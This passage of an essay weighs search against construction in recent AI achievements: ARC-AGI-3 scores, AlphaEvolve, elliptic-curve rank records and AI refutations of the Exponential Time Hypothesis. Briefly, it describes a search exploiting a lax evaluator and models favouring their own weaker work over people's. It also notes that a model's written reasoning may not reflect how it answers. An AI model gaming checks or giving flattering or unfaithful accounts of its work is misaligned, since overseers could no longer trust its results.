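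Changes to a model's memory offer a better clue. In the standard harness that OpenAI examined in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and eventually lost the record of its oldest moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. It did better with less computation because it could keep what it had already built. The people who counted triangles in an imagined figure had much the same trouble when the image faded and they had to rebuild it.

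GPT-6 Astra's costs fit this explanation. In the standard harness, the medium reasoning setting scored 38.6 per cent and cost $48,090, while the highest setting scored 62.7 per cent for little more than half as much. Thinking harder about each move presumably helped the model understand the games sooner and finish them in fewer moves. With the adapter, even the setting with no extra reasoning scored 96.7 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is true of this comparison, but a harness can preserve only ideas the model has had. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much less from similar settings.

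The evidence therefore suggests that scores rose mainly because systems had better models of the games, and that search did much of the planning once a model was good enough. A stricter test would vary how far ahead a system's planner searches while keeping its program fixed, then vary the program while keeping the planner fixed. The experiment in the small simulated environment described earlier came close to the second half of this test. A planner with an exact program did well there, while one with a language model's predictions scored zero.

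Even a perfect score does not show how much of a world model was new. Walls, guards and patrols are common in games, and the language models were presumably trained on the code of many of them. This is compatible with the construction account, in which solvers build from remembered parts. On Chollet's measure, though, all that training counts as experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score includes only the actions taken in the new game.

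The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a system that experiments carefully can eventually check whether its model is right. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI systems can create new ideas, not only apply known ones.

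## Mathematical discoveries by AI: what was searched and what was built

Open problems in mathematics already test whether AI systems can create new ideas, because nobody knows the answers in advance. AI systems have solved many such problems since 2025, but it is hard to tell whether they did so by construction or by search, because companies usually publish a finished proof and very little about how their system found it. AlphaEvolve is an exception, because its makers designed it as a search and described how it works.

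### AlphaEvolve: a search through programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. The system takes programs from its database, along with prompts.
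2. Language models rewrite parts of these programs.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

If the system kept only the best programs, they would soon all look alike, so it preserves some variety, for example by letting separate populations develop side by side.

A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suits this loop well. The solver lays rectangular tiles on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, and has to use as few tiles as possible. On a 4 by 4 grid, leaving a diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but a pinwheel takes only five. In this diagram, each letter marks one tile:

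| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | |
| Row 3 | | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | | D |

On the full grid, the diagonal arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best one takes 2,112. An evaluator only has to check that an arrangement follows the rules and count its tiles. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement. This shows that 2,112 tiles are enough, but proving that fewer won't work takes a separate argument, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

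AlphaEvolve's candidates are programs, and a program can describe an arrangement with a rule instead of listing every tile. The system therefore searches descriptions as well as solutions. This is the higher-level search that Wiggins proposed, with the candidates and the scoring specified in advance.

The tile problem was one of 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study by Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Adam Wagner. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One improvement was on the finite field Kakeya problem, the problem of how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction, in a number system with finitely many numbers. The improvements are stronger evidence of discovery than the rediscoveries, since the known constructions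 may have been in the language models' training data.

The evaluator has to be very strict, because a search for high scores will also find the evaluator's mistakes. AlphaEvolve has improved a lower bound on a kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball without overlapping. In two dimensions, the balls can be pictured as coins, and the answer is six. If an evaluator checked each coin for overlap only with the next one on the list, a program could place coins alternately at two opposite spots around the central coin, and a thousand coins would pass.

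Preventing such results takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide it toward valid solutions. Many of these details emerged only during the experiments. An account of AlphaEvolve's search loop alone would therefore leave out how people kept revising the problem in response to what it found, much as Visser's designers kept restructuring theirs.

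### Elliptic curves: searching where a person had pointed

Recent searches for unusual elliptic curves depended even more on human preparation. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and number theorists study its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions. For example, (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) lie on the curve *y*² = *x*³ + 17. The line through them meets the curve again at (4, 9), since 81 = 64 + 17. Drawing more lines and reflecting points across the *x*-axis generates every rational point on this curve from the first two. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent starting points it needs, which here is 2.

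Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, used an internal version of the language model Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, but both knew the field well.

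In October the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a curve of rank at least 32 that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found. The two large coefficients in its equation have 71 and 106 digits. The three have since found another curve of this rank, and a group at the University of Sydney has found a third.

Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular surface into curves that are likely to have high rank. Elkies built the search space, and people and AI systems searched it two decades later. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI "a real participant in the search" but credits a human with the geometric object behind the records.

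Li also found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the space changed during the search. Quanta Magazine does not explain how he found them or whether AI helped, though finding them is the step that most resembles construction.

Lewis Combes, one of the Sydney group, half-expected that the rank 30 and 31 curves were a sign of an unpublished method for reaching any rank. Such a method would have produced new records every week, but these did not appear. His colleague Blair Butler thinks finding out whether ranks have a limit would take a "genuine new idea". Another record would not settle the question, since a curve of rank 33 would be compatible with a limit of 34.

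### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI systems had to find a new method to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and no single example would have been enough. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes 3-SAT as a set of *n* on/off switches and a list of rules, each about at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is ...". The solver must determine whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule.

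With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Their hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT with *n* switches takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, as if a solver had to try every setting of a fixed fraction of the switches. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

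OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that disproves it, with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. The exponent is a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). It grows with the number of switches but becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so no fixed *c* works.

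Both algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules, which also reveals whether there are any. One can count settings without listing them. For example, suppose three switches, *x*, *y* and *z*, have the rules "*x* or *y* is on" and "*y* or *z* is on". If *y* is on, *x* and *z* can each be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 settings. If *y* is off, *x* and *z* must both be on, which gives one more. The total is five, found without going through all eight settings. This works because the rules share only one switch. In hard problems, however one groups the rules, the groups share many switches.

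Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm deals with the shared switches:

1. It puts the rules into groups and gives each group a table showing which settings of its own switches are allowed.
2. Each group gets its own copy of any switch it shares. An equality test is worth 1 if two copies agree and 0 if they differ.
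3. The algorithm replaces whole sets of equality tests with sums of positive and negative terms. These cancel when the copies disagree.
4. Each term is easy to calculate if the groups are merged in the right order, and the order can differ from term to term.
5. The merged groups form a smaller problem of the same kind, so the algorithm applies the same steps to them.

If *a* and *b* stand for the two copies in a single test, with 1 for on and −1 for off, the test equals (1 + *ab*)/2, which is 1 when the copies agree and 0 when they differ. The first term is constant and the second depends only on the product of one number from each group, so the two groups no longer have to be examined together. But replacing every test separately would double the number of terms each time and save no work, so the algorithm needs formulas that handle many tests at once.

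Adding a level to the recursion squares the number of groups that the algorithm can handle. In the version that Majdoddin mostly uses, it also divides the exponent for each shared bit by √2. Starting from four groups, chosen here only for illustration, this gives:

| Extra levels | Groups | Exponent compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 0.35 |
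| 4 | about 4.3 billion | 0.25 |

Each level doubles the logarithm of the number of groups. The exponent therefore shrinks as one over the square root of that logarithm, which is why the running time contains √(log *n*).

OpenAI's algorithm uses polynomials instead. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, identify its central method as rational interpolation, which means recovering an expression from enough of its values. The rule "*x* or *y* is on" can be written as 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), with 1 for on and 0 for off. This equals 1 when a setting obeys the rule and 0 when it doesn't. It also has a value when a switch is neither on nor off, such as ¾ when *x* and *y* are both ½. The algorithm evaluates such expressions at fractions and uses the results to calculate how many on-or-off settings obey every rule.

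Neither algorithm has any practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses (rules), so it is blind search on any problem that fits in a computer. Majdoddin estimated that, for problems with equal numbers of clauses and variables, the bound proved for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only when there are at least about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. He lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

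### A known description and a new operation

Whether the key step was a new representation depends partly on what was already known. Turning logical formulas into polynomials was a familiar technique, and so was writing a count as a network of linked tables, so the systems did not have to invent either representation. They found operations on these representations that avoided exponential growth, which human researchers had not managed in decades of work.

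Majdoddin's analysis of small networks helps show how new Anthropic's operation was. When four tables are linked in every possible pair and each of the six links can take *N* values, going through all the combinations takes about *N*⁶ steps. Two established families of methods need at least *N*⁴. The signed sums reduce this to about *N*³·⁹³, a figure that relies on two recent preprints about matrix multiplication. With three tables or fewer, the signed sums offer no advantage over an established family. The gain at four tables is small, but it is good evidence that the algorithm isn't just an old method in different notation.

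This resembles the mutilated chessboard, where colouring the squares did not help resolution without an operation for counting. A useful representation seems to consist of a description and the operations that exploit it. If so, asking whether the 3-SAT result used a new representation is too coarse, because it mostly combined an old description with a mostly new operation.

The new operation also used some existing parts. One of Majdoddin's constructions for four tables uses the eight-square identity, a nineteenth-century formula for writing the product of two sums of eight squares as another sum of eight squares. Anthropic's references include several works on octonions, the eight-dimensional numbers related to this identity. Using old algebra to count switch settings fits construction from remembered parts and search about equally well, since a generator trained on the literature could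 have tried many such formulas before one worked.

The new operation also has limits. Majdoddin proves that a large class of algorithms with two rounds of merging can't achieve a running time of 2 to the power *n*¹⁻ᶜ for any fixed *c* above zero. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a surviving conjecture from 1990, is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm for 3-SAT can achieve such a running time. Refuting this conjecture would therefore require a different kind of step, because no algorithm in Majdoddin's class can do it.

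Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, aiming for clarity rather than speed. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible proofs. Majdoddin instead had Claude models search for and develop his proofs, while he set the research questions and chose among the directions the models proposed.

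### What the companies report about the process

According to a provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This is strong evidence that the model, not a person, thought of the new operation. But the statement doesn't describe what the model did with those tokens, which are roughly equivalent to a hundred long novels. It might have tried thousands of unrelated approaches, or kept one central idea and repaired the details until they worked.

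The model's output could serve as the record for a protocol study, though on a much larger scale than usual. Researchers could count the approaches the model abandoned and check whether a directing structure survived its failures, which is where the two accounts of problem solving differ. They would need to be careful, because what a model writes may not fully reflect how it reaches an answer.

We can also learn little from the scale of a search about where its ideas came from. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, together they did about a hundred years of work.

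The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out; otherwise, the agents may have found the approach as well. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute because the proof is correct either way.

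Lists of published successes also omit the failures. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. Like pass@k with many attempts, the list of solved problems shows what the system can do but not how reliably. The failures would be at least as interesting for the construction account, because they might show whether the system lacked a suitable representation or had one and ran out of time.

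AI models have done less well on work that cannot be checked automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

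Reusing ideas is not evidence against construction, but relying on a first attempt is a more serious weakness, because construction requires revising an account of the problem when it fails. The AI systems' preference for their own work suggests that they didn't revise partly because they failed to detect errors. In mathematics, Lean can reject a faulty proof, and the system can then try again. A research report has no such test, so the system has to evaluate whether its own account of the problem is good enough.

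Even in mathematics, a system can't learn from a proof checker which idea to try next. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits he didn't foresee AI models finding proofs themselves so soon, and he has given up predicting what they will prove next. He still believes that settling whether P equals NP, the central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, will take new techniques that AI won't develop on its own.
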